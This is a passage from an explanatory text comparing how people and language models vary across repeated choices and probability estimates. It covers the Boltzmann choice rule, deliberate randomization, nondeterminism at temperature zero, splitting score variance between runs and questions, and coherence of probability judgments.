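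The last row distinguishes added noise from random preference. A gamble that pays 11 or 91 tokens dominates one that pays 10 or 90 at the same odds, because each payoff is one token higher. Anyone who likes money should prefer it, however cautious they are. In the random-preference account, the same utility function values both gambles, so a cautious mood lowers both values but leaves their order unchanged. In the added-noise account, noise changes each gamble's value separately, so it can easily reverse their order when the payoffs differ by only one token.

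People's choices match the random-preference column much more closely when one gamble dominates the other. Sanborn and colleagues cite inconsistency rates of 2.39% and 5.48% for such pairs in two experiments, compared with about 25% for gambles with similar expected values. A constant slip rate can't explain this difference. It can't explain Mosteller and Nogee's curves either, because it would make acceptance jump from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ at the threshold, whereas their curves rise gradually.

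Agranov and Ortoleva's data are similarly hard to explain with added noise. The researchers asked 80 students three times, with other questions in between, to choose between the wide and narrow gambles, and 45% of the students changed their answer at least once. The same students also chose three times between 98 tokens for certain and 103 tokens for certain. Nobody changed their answer, although the gap in average payout was slightly smaller than between the two gambles. Fitting the Boltzmann rule to the 45%, with tokens as utility and the same $b$ for everybody, gives $b = 0.27$. With that value, the rule predicts that 49% of the students would change their answer about the certain amounts.

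Tokens may be a poor measure of utility. A risk-averse student might value the wide and narrow gambles almost equally and still see a clear difference between 98 and 103. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore estimated each student's risk aversion from a separate investment task. Students were still 39 to 49 percentage points more likely to change their answers on hard pairs, such as the wide and narrow gambles, than on dominated pairs, depending on the utility measure and which students were included.

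They conclude that the utility gap explains little of the variation, which may be too strong. They had picked the hard pairs because people in a pilot split about evenly on them and took a long time to decide, so inconsistent choices on these pairs aren't surprising. All four hard pairs also had gaps of at most 7.25 tokens, while the easy pairs without dominance had gaps of at least 15. The dominated pairs are better evidence for the conclusion. When students chose between 17 tokens for certain and an even chance of 17 or 18, a gap of half a token, only 6% changed their answer.

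Sanborn and colleagues mention that the added-noise account can be repaired by adding a step in which people notice dominance, or by letting the noise depend on the pair of gambles. They consider random preferences simpler. But random preferences alone predict that people never choose dominated gambles, so that account also needs an addition, a small slip rate.

### Telling people that the question will repeat

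Each account so far treats inconsistency as unintentional, caused by slips, noise or changes of mood. If that is right, people who know they are answering the same question three times in a row should mostly give the same answer. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this with the same 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles.

In one part of the experiment, the students made 40 choices among ten pairs of gambles. The repeats were spread out, and the students were not warned about them. In a later part, the researchers told the students that each question would come up three times in a row. They paid the students for one choice drawn at random from both parts, so nobody could build a portfolio of gambles by choosing differently each time. The second part left out three of the ten pairs, two dominated and one easy. The table shows the share of students who changed their answer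 on at least one pair of each kind.

| Pairs of gambles | Repeats spread out, no warning | Repeats in a row, announced |
|---|---|---|
| One gamble dominates | 6% | 0% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% |
| Any | 90% | 71% |

The shares for hard pairs are so high partly because each student could change an answer on any of four pairs. On a typical hard pair, 46% of students changed their answer when the repeats were spread out and 41% when the researchers announced them, a surprisingly small difference. When a student's three answers to a pair aren't all the same, two of the three possible comparisons show a disagreement, so these figures correspond to reversal rates of about 31% and 27%.

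The students did not seem to work out the question again each time. On hard pairs, their median response time was 7 seconds for the first answer and 2 seconds for the next two. The later times were not statistically different from those on a dominated pair, where students presumably just moved the mouse and clicked.

Most of them said they had changed their answers on purpose. Two assistants sorted written explanations from 52 students whose answers had changed in the announced part. They classified 41 as deliberate, 6 as changes of mind, 1 as the result of indifference and none as mistakes. Roughly 70% of the deliberate group mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. The students gave these explanations after the fact, though, and the questionnaire asked why they had chosen different options, which encourages even someone who had no reason to give one.

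The students' willingness to pay is harder to dismiss. In the first part, each pair also appeared once with a third option, in which a computer would flip a coin to pick the gamble and deduct one token from the winnings. At least once, 29% of the students chose the coin, mostly on hard pairs. Expected utility theory gives no reason to pay for it. If a person gets A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, the mixture is worth

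$$q\,U(A) + (1-q)\,U(B) \le \max\{U(A),\,U(B)\}$$

so it is never better than the better of the two gambles.

Agranov and Ortoleva use a model in which people are unsure how to value a gamble and judge it by its worst valuation. Such people can prefer a coin flip between two gambles to either gamble alone. Suppose gamble A is worth 50 tokens by one standard and 36 by another, while B is worth 36 by the first and 44 by the second. Each is worth 36 at worst, but a coin flip between them is worth more than 36 by both standards, so they would prefer the flip. The model also predicts that people who randomize will more often violate expected utility in other ways, and Agranov and Ortoleva found a weak correlation of this kind.

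The experiment doesn't completely rule out random preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva assumed that tastes stay fixed while someone answers the same question three times, and they acknowledge that a model in which tastes are redrawn at random every few seconds would fit their data. They also ran three short follow-up experiments without the coin, which might have given students the idea of randomizing. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology chose three times between the wide and narrow gambles for ten times the money, half changed their answer. So did 34% of students who chose between payments at different dates and 42% of those who chose how to divide money among three people.

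Indifference could also explain why people change their answers, since people with no preference between two gambles have no reason to choose the same one each time. But indifference should disappear as soon as one option becomes noticeably better. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) had participants compare a fixed option with a series of alternatives and let them randomize at each step. Most participants chose to randomize in most questions, over wide ranges of value.

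Deliberate randomization causes a problem for goal inference. Suppose someone prefers a mixture with a two-thirds chance of the wide gamble to either gamble alone, and so picks the wide gamble twice in three choices. The person made no mistake, but a method using the Boltzmann rule would infer a weak preference for the wide gamble and one mistake.

### Is the noise a defect?

Kahneman and his co-authors treat noise as something to reduce, but Sanborn and colleagues argue that much of it is a by-product of how the brain handles uncertainty and helps it do so. On their account, the brain can't compute the probability of every possible explanation of what it perceives, so it considers a few, moving from one to another by small random steps and occasional large jumps. The randomness keeps the search from getting stuck on the first fairly good explanation, as it would if it always moved to a better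 one nearby. People give different answers because they consider different explanations each time.

They argue that the noise enters during thinking, not in perception or movement. They describe an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues in which people combined several visual cues to choose a category. The researchers repeated trials to separate consistent mistakes from random ones, and attributed two-thirds of the noise in behaviour to randomness in the inference itself.

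The pattern of the noise also matters. When people try to press a key a thousand times at three-second intervals, most intervals differ only slightly from the one before, but a few differ by far more than a normal distribution would predict. Their errors are also correlated over long stretches of trials. Sanborn and colleagues show that a search with small steps and occasional jumps produces both features, unlike independent normal noise.

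That is good evidence about estimates of time, and they cite similar results for price predictions. It is weaker evidence about gambles, and they acknowledge that their framework still needs extending to choices between preferences. Some findings about gambles fit the theory but give it little support. For example, people choose less predictably when they have to do another mental task at the same time. This could be because they consider fewer possibilities or because the extra work causes more mistakes.

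Noise can also help a search and still harm the final choice. Sanborn and colleagues accept that a driver who has to press the correct pedal is better off with less noise. Their argument is strongest for a brain with limited time and computing power, which could remove the noise only by giving up the search or searching for much longer. Their argument and Kahneman's complaint can both be right, because his is about the harm done by the resulting answers.

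### How well the Boltzmann rule fits people

The Boltzmann choice rule is only an approximation for people too. Of the rule's properties, human choice comes closest to satisfying dependence on the value gap between the options. Mosteller and Nogee's participants accepted better bets more often, and people rarely change their minds when one gamble is far better. The main exception is when one gamble dominates the other, because people then choose consistently even if the gap is tiny.

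Repeated choices between the same gambles are not independent. The long-range correlations that Sanborn and colleagues describe come mostly from estimates and response times, but deliberate randomization also makes choices depend on earlier ones. For example, a student who wants to try both gambles considers the first two answers when choosing the third.

This evidence does not show whether people have one stable ranking, as in the added-noise account, or rankings that vary, as in the random-preference account. Distinguishing the two accounts without relying on dominance requires a third option and a test such as strong stochastic transitivity.

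These experiments also provide little evidence about how irrelevant features affect choices. Agranov and Ortoleva gave each student the questions in one of two orders and found the same results with both. But they displayed each pair of gambles the same way every time, apart from the added coin option, so they could not have detected an effect of layout or wording.

The degree of rationality, $b$, is clearly not constant. Mental load makes people noisier, and practice makes some of them more consistent. $b$ also changes from one question to the next for the same person. With tokens as utility, 0.27 fits the students' choices between the wide and narrow gambles. For the choice between 98 and 103 tokens, $b$ would have to be about 1.1, four times as large, for the rule to predict that as few as one student in 80 would waver. An observer who still used 0.27 would treat a student's choice of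 103 tokens over 98 as only four-to-one evidence that the student prefers more money to less.

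## Identical prompts, different answers

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times in separate runs without the memory and learning that complicate retests of people. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 research hypotheses was true or false. They took the hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and compared ChatGPT's answers with the articles' findings. They ran the test in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini.

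| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed verdicts | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Reported consistency | 80.2% | 86.8% |

In Cicek and colleagues' study, "consistency" appears to be the share of hypotheses that received ten identical verdicts. They don't define the term, but the all-right and all-wrong shares add up to it exactly in both years. Some press reports confused it with the share that ChatGPT got right every time. For example, Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* gave the consistency as about 73%, which leaves out about 100 hypotheses that got the same wrong answer all ten times.

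Giving the same answer ten times is also much harder than giving it twice, as a typical retest of people requires. An agent that gives one answer 95% of the time has an agreement rate of 90.5% between two runs, but it will give that answer ten times in a row only 60% of the time. If ten runs split 9–1 on a hypothesis, two runs picked from the ten will disagree 20% of the time. If they split 5–5, the figure is 56%. Applying this calculation to the breakdown that Cicek and colleagues report puts ChatGPT's agreement rate between 90% and 96% in 2024, and between 93% and 97% in 2025.

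Part of that agreement comes from ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true". In 2025 it was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Given its overall accuracy of 80%, it must have answered "true" in at least 80% of runs. Random answers with that share of "true" would agree at least 68% of the time.

Cicek and colleagues don't give the temperature or say whether each repeat began in a new chat. According to Washington State University's press release about the study, *AI gets a D*, they used free, commonly available tools, which suggests default settings. If they repeated the prompt within one chat, the earlier verdicts became part of the later prompts, and the ten answers were not independent runs. In the 2024 data, accuracy ranged from 75% to 78% over the ten rounds, and a statistical test found that independent runs would produce differences this large only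 about one time in 500. So something besides sampling may have changed between rounds, such as the contents of the chat or the version of the model.

### Repeat measurements on newer models

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", describing a line of 4 to 1,024 people. They asked a yes/no question about the two people at the ends. Two answers to the same prompt agreed 96.4% of the time for GPT-4.1, 93.7% for GPT-5, 78.0% for Qwen3.5-27B and 75.1% for GPT-5 mini. Random guesses would agree about half the time.

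When Jiang and Zhai reworded the statements without changing their meaning, agreement fell by another 6 to 11 percentage points. Rewording caused more disagreement than sampling did for GPT-4.1, but less for GPT-5 mini.

Newer models also change some of their answers between runs. *CatchBench* (2026) asks models to name a step in each of 126 records of AI agents at work. Two runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named different steps in 9 records (about 93% agreement), and two runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 (about 95%). The two Claude runs still had the same total score.

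Total scores generally hide much of the variation because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a model answers 400 of them the same way every time but is right half the time on the other 100. Two runs will differ on about 50 questions, but their totals will typically differ by about 7, or 1.4 percentage points. Small changes in totals, such as the 0.2 to 1.6 points in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), can therefore occur even when many answers change.

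In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time. The two models' scores were not clearly different in the first run alone.

Answers to open-ended questions can vary in many more ways. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight models 100 customer-support records and asked about the main reasons for feedback, the main problems and the most requested features. They requested ten answers to each question. They used each provider's default sampling settings because the providers offer no common temperature control.

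To compare two answers, Bagal and colleagues matched themes with similar names and calculated what they call theme churn:

$$d = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}$$

Here $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and $M$ is the number that match. If two answers list five themes each and share two, the churn is 0.6. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.71. Themes that appeared in both answers usually kept their relative order, and their counts differed by roughly 8% to 25%.

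These figures depend heavily on how similar two names must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs on the same 100 records, Claude Fable 5 had a churn of 0.55. A looser matching rule reduced it to 0.36 and a stricter one raised it to 0.81.

Measures of overall text similarity make answers look much steadier. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compares answers to 15 prompts about H5N1 bird flu, and the average scores for both models lie between 0.93 and 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. But two answers about the same subject in the same style can score high even if they recommend different things. For goal inference, the variation that matters is in the model's choices, which can change even when the wording is similar or the total score is stable.

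### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Choosing words at temperature zero involves no random sampling, yet answers still vary, both from commercial services and from models that researchers run on their own machines. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the variation to rounding and to how busy the server is.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers many times before it produces a token.

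He multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical down to the last digit. This doesn't fit the explanation many people had assumed, that the order varies because the processor's cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. The operations that produce a model's token scores are normally just as repeatable, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give the same answers.

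An individual user can't control the set of requests, however. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger when the server is busier. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the additions happen in a different order and the scores change slightly. No information from other people's prompts leaks into the answer.

To see how much this matters, He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

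Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the choice of token only when the two highest scores are almost equal. This is a little like the Boltzmann rule, in which close options produce the most variation, except that the close options here are tokens. Both tokens lead to correct statements about where Feynman was born, so the 80 different texts do not mean 80 different opinions about him.

He then replaced the operations with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes adding the fix to SGLang, a widely available program for running models. Variation at temperature zero is therefore a side effect of how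 people run the models, and they can remove it if they accept slower software.

### Variation between runs and between questions

A model's score on a test could change for two reasons. The model might answer the same questions differently next time, or the test might contain different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source prediction noise and the second data noise. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ questions, then

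$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left side is the total variance of a single right-or-wrong result. The first term on the right is variance between questions, and the second is variance between runs.

Suppose a model answers ten questions repeatedly, always getting six right and two wrong, and getting the other two right half the time. Its average accuracy is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Variation between runs on the two uncertain questions accounts for 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05 of this, and differences between the questions account for the remaining 0.16.

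Two runs on question $i$ disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the between-run variance is half the reversal rate. The split can therefore be applied to the research hypotheses. In 2025 ChatGPT's total variance was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its reversal rate was between about 3% and 7%, so differences between runs made up roughly 8% to 22% of the variance.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. An automatic judge tested every program. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance and differences between runs for 26%. The between-run share ranged from 5% to 41% across models.

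More runs reduce only the between-run part. With $R$ runs on each of $N$ questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs. For the median model, Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the uncertainty about the score by only 14%. If repetition matters little, one run goes a long way. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of how many brands models recommend, 83.8% of the variance lies between combinations of model and question. One run separates these combinations with a reliability of 0.84, and five runs raise it to 0.96.

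When two models are compared on the same questions, Wang finds that noise between runs is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one model's results from another's cancels most of the variance between questions. The random variation between runs doesn't cancel, because each model's answers are sampled separately. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from variation between runs was about twice the standard error from the choice of questions. The opposite conclusion can still be right when the aim is to describe one model.

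Wang also found that lowering the temperature can change how the total variation is split between runs and questions without changing the total. On a test of reasoning about code, variation between runs was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and variation between questions was larger at 0.2. In the equation, the total $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ depends only on average accuracy, so it stays the same if average accuracy does. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in 70% of runs, and at a lower temperature it answers 70% of the questions correctly in every run and the rest incorrectly in every run. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but it makes as many errors as before. Someone who saw only the lower-temperature answers could not tell that the model's answers had varied at the higher temperature.

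*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that calculating an experiment's own noise floor takes at least two runs per question. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three. With so few runs, chance differences in the averages make the questions look more varied than they are. Wang subtracts this effect with the same kind of correction used for people's repeated estimates.

### Temperature over tokens and over whole answers

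For a single token, temperature acts as the inverse of the rationality constant $b$, since lowering the temperature and raising $b$ both concentrate probability on the most likely options. This equivalence can fail for an answer made of several tokens.

Suppose a model's first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. After X, it gives one of two answers, X1 or X2, with equal probability. After Y, it always gives Y1. At a temperature of 1, X1 and X2 therefore each have a probability of 0.3, and Y1 is the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.4.

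At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each token's probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The first token is now Y with probability

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.6^2+0.4^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.52} \approx 0.31$$

and Y1 has the same probability, because nothing else can follow Y. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the whole answers instead gives Y1

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.3^2+0.3^2+0.4^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.34} \approx 0.47$$

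| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Whole answers sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| X2 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| Y1 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.471 |

At a temperature of zero, the program always starts with X, so it never gives Y1, even though Y1 was the most likely answer before the temperature was lowered.

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods generally differ and gives a similar example with two-token answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which ordinary temperature does at every token and whole-answer sharpening does only once, over complete answers. Whole-answer sharpening accounts for the later division of X's probability between two answers. The next-token probabilities alone don't contain that information, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*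 (2026) points out.

Under the Boltzmann rule, doubling $b$ squares the probability of every option and rescales the results, so it would raise Y1 to 0.47. Someone who inferred preferences from this model's answers to the same prompt would conclude that it prefers Y1 at a temperature of 1, but X1 and X2 at 0.5. No change in $b$ can account for this difference, because changing $b$ never changes which option is most likely.

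An important exception is when the whole answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", and the model writes nothing before it. Halving the temperature then has exactly the same effect as doubling $b$. Many choice experiments ask for answers in this form. The equivalence does not hold when a model reasons in writing first, because its answer then depends on many earlier tokens.

The effect of temperature also depends on what counts as one answer. If X1 and X2 are the same verdict in different words, that verdict starts with a probability of 0.60. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the verdicts raises it to 0.69, while applying the same temperature to the three texts lowers it to 0.53. So researchers who want to adjust the randomness of a model's decisions first have to say which texts express the same decision.

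### Independence between runs and dependence within a run

Separate runs share no state, but they are independent only when the question is fixed. A model that gets an easy question right once will probably get it right again, so five correct answers to one question are weaker evidence of its general ability than correct answers to five different questions. When Zhou and colleagues treated all 495 attempts by a model as independent, the margin of error for its performance on new problems was about half as wide as it should have been.

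The way a company runs its model can also keep repeated answers from being independent. Zhou and colleagues mention caching, in which a server reuses stored results, and gradual changes in the service. Both are hard to detect from outside. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 deliberately flawed problems in three runs. In a new round of data collection that started about a day later, the number rejected fell by more than the spread of those three runs. Either the model on the server had changed, or three runs had been too few to show how much its answers vary.

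Each token drawn in a run depends on everything the program has already written. In the example with X and Y, drawing X first rules out Y1 for the rest of the run.

The same can happen with opinions. Suppose each run of a model answers a ten-item questionnaire about a plan. In 70% of runs the first answer favours the plan, and each later answer independently matches the first 95% of the time. Two later answers agree 90.5% of the time if they come from the same run, but only 56% of the time if they come from different runs. An experimenter with only one completed questionnaire would mistake the agreement among its answers for a firm opinion.

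The customer-feedback study suggests how much an early commitment can matter. A model given only the raw records has to invent categories in each run, and the themes it reports depend on those categories. Bagal and colleagues also tested a system in which the model looks up a stored list of themes. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, theme churn was 0.77 with only the raw records and 0.10 with this system. Part of the reduction is probably because the system also stored which records belonged to each theme, which left the model less to judge. Dividing the records among ten separate calls and combining the results, without a shared list, gave a churn of 0.84.

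## Repeated probability estimates from people and models

Repeated numerical estimates reveal more about the distribution of an agent's noise than repeated true/false verdicts do, because they show how far an answer moves and in which direction. Psychologists often assume, as Sanborn and colleagues describe, that a response is a fixed function of the question plus an independent, normally distributed error. The error would then be about equally large for every question, and averaging enough answers would remove it. People's probability estimates don't fit either prediction. In January 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported the same for language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*.

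### Five answers to each question

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all now several generations old, on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather, such as whether a randomly selected day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. The other half were mostly political or economic, such as whether Europe would grow poorer by 2025 and whether unemployment there would rise above 20%.

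For each pair, the researchers asked for the probability of A, of B, of both, of A without B, of B without A, and of at least one of the two, which made 144 questions in total. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first. To measure the scatter, the researchers submitted each prompt five times at a temperature of 1 and calculated the mean and variance of the five answers.

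The plot of variance against mean was an inverted U, with answers varying most when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Repeated judgments by people have the same pattern, although the height and width of the curve differ from person to person and from event to event. The larger models had lower and wider curves than the smaller ones, so their answers varied less and their averages came closer to 0 and 1.

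### Checking estimates against the rules of probability

The six questions about each pair also test whether the estimates are coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability. For example, the chance that a day in England is rainy plus the chance that it is cold but not rainy must equal the chance that it is rainy, cold or both. Equations like this, called probability identities, hold whatever the true probabilities are, so an experimenter can detect incoherence without knowing them.

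The table gives three of them, where ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Each expression should equal zero.

| Probability identity | Surplus of positive terms | Value if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A∩B) − P(A∪B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B∩¬A) − P(A∪B) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(A∩B) + P(A∩¬B) + P(B∩¬A) − P(A∪B) | 2 | 1 |

If errors were random and averaged zero, the expressions would still average zero. In people's estimates, identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms do average about zero, but those with one surplus positive term average above zero, and those with two average about twice as high. The last column of the table shows the same progression for an agent that answers 0.5 to everything, which suggests that people's estimates lie partway between the coherent value and 0.5.

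All four models also showed this pattern. It was slightly weaker at a temperature of zero but persisted, so most of the bias must already be present in the probabilities the program samples from.

### Misread samples or a cautious prior

Zhu and Griffiths discuss two theories of why people's estimates behave this way. In both, a person has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$ for each event but can't access it directly, so they draw a few mental samples, for instance by imagining several days and counting the rainy ones.

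Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed the "probability theory plus noise" model in 2014. In their account the person sometimes misreads a sample and counts a rainy day as dry, or a dry day as rainy. If this happens with probability $d$, the average estimate is

$$(1-d)\,\theta + d\,(1-\theta) = d + (1-2d)\,\theta$$

which lies between $\theta$ and 0.5. Misreading pulls a high probability down because there are more rainy days than dry ones to misread.

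The Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020, has no misreading. The person reads every sample correctly but doesn't fully trust a small number of them, since rain on five imagined days out of five hardly proves that rain is certain. So the person combines the samples with a prior, an initial expectation about how likely events are. The prior works like $\beta$ extra samples in favour of the event and $\beta$ against. If $x$ of $N$ samples favour the event, the estimate is

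$$\frac{x+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With $N=5$ and $\beta=1$, only six estimates are possible, from 1/7 (0.14) to 6/7 (0.86). Because $x$ varies from one occasion to the next, so does the estimate, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{N\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

For a true probability of 0.9, the mean is (4.5 + 1)/7 = 0.79 and the variance is 0.45/49 = 0.0092, which is a standard deviation of 0.10. The misreading model gives exactly the same means if $d$ is 1/7, but its estimates are more scattered:

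| True probability | Average estimate, both models | Standard deviation, Bayesian Sampler | Standard deviation, misread samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Both models also explain the identities. Each estimate equals 5/7 of the true probability plus a constant 1/7. In an identity, the true probabilities cancel, and the constants also cancel if there are as many positive terms as negative ones. One extra positive term leaves 1/7, or about 0.14, and two leave 2/7, or about 0.29.

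In the Bayesian Sampler, the small number of samples causes both the scatter and the shift, because a prior has more influence when there is less evidence. With 50 samples instead of 5, estimates for an event with probability 0.9 would average 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Drawing more samples for each estimate reduces both, while averaging repeated estimates reduces only the scatter. At $N=5$, a single estimate for the same event has a root-mean-square error of 0.15, and averaging can't reduce the error below 0.11.

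Suppose someone cares only about average winnings, but their estimates of a 90% chance average 79% and their estimates of a 10% chance average 21%. On average, they would value a 90% chance of $100 at $79 and a 10% chance of $100 at $21. An observer who assumes that errors cancel would wrongly conclude that the person dislikes risk in the first case and likes it in the second.

### Whether the same curve implies the same cause

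*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the curves for GPT-4 and for people side by side as a sign of similar biases. Zhu and Griffiths go further, suggesting that the Bayesian Sampler may describe what the language models do. They acknowledge that the models' answers don't favour it over the misreading model. They rely instead on a theoretical argument that, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to Bayesian inference about the process that produced the text, which here would include the probability of the event.

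One of those assumptions, exchangeability, means roughly that order doesn't matter, and they accept that it may not hold for tokens. The derivation also describes a model that gives its single most likely answer (greedy decoding), whereas the inverted U comes from answers sampled at a temperature of 1. So the argument might explain why the average shifts, but not the scatter.

An inverted U is also easy to produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mean close to 1 leaves little room for variation. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, give a short proof. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number itself, so for any answers $Q$ on this scale with mean $\mu$,

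$$\text{Var}(Q) = E(Q^2)-\mu^2 \le \mu-\mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$$

The standard deviation therefore can't exceed 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, 0.3 when it is 0.9, or 0.1 when it is 0.99. These limits are well above the values in the Sampler example, so they don't determine the whole curve. But the curve must still fall toward zero as the mean approaches 0 or 1, whatever causes the variation.

Rounding errors in the hardware produce a similar shape. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they noticeably change token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but have much less effect near 0 and 1. The softmax is enough to explain the drop at the ends, without mental samples or priors. If there are two possible tokens and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount $\delta$, a token's probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is $0.25\,\delta$ at 0.5 but only $0.01\,\delta$ at 0.99.

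Five answers are also too few to measure the variance of the answers to any one question well. If answers were normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 0.16, the standard deviation calculated from five of them would fall between 0.06 and 0.27 in 95% of cases. The overall shape is more reliable because it is based on 144 questions.

A less obvious problem is that the mean and variance come from the same five answers. Suppose a model answers 0.1 half the time and 0.9 half the time, whatever the question. About 6% of the sets of five will contain only one of the two values, giving a mean of 0.1 or 0.9 and no variance. The rest will contain both values, giving means closer to 0.5 and a large variance. The plot would show an inverted U even though every question has the same true mean and variance. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the mean from some runs and the variance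 from others.

### Reasoning models and the middle of the scale

Repeated estimates from newer models vary much less. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, to rate how likely one statement made another on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, the models rated how likely it was that traffic was worse than usual, given that there was an accident on the highway. Each model rated each of the 210 pairs of statements 30 times at its default temperature, and 25 to 30 people rated each pair, once each.

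The people disagreed most about pairs with a median rating near the middle of the scale, and they never all agreed that a pair was moderately likely. The models almost always varied less than the people did, and Gemini 3 did so on every pair. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost the same number every time.

Each person rated a pair only once, so the human spread includes level noise and stable pattern noise, while the models' spread comes entirely from differences between runs. This makes the gap between people and models look larger than it is.

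The models also rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, so there is little data where the inverted U peaks. The 2024 curve may therefore describe those four models, or models that answer without reasoning, better than it describes language models in general.

### Coherence in newer models

GPT-5 looks almost perfectly coherent in one comparison with people. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used answers from 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Biden and Trump were to win various states. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each participant, at a temperature of 1, and told it that person's age, gender, education and home state.

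The chance that Trump wins a state and the chance that Biden wins it should add up to 1. People's answers missed this by 0.248 on average and GPT-5's by 0.00004. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners in two states should also add up to 1. People missed by 1.25, more than if they had answered 50% every time, while GPT-5 missed by 0.001.

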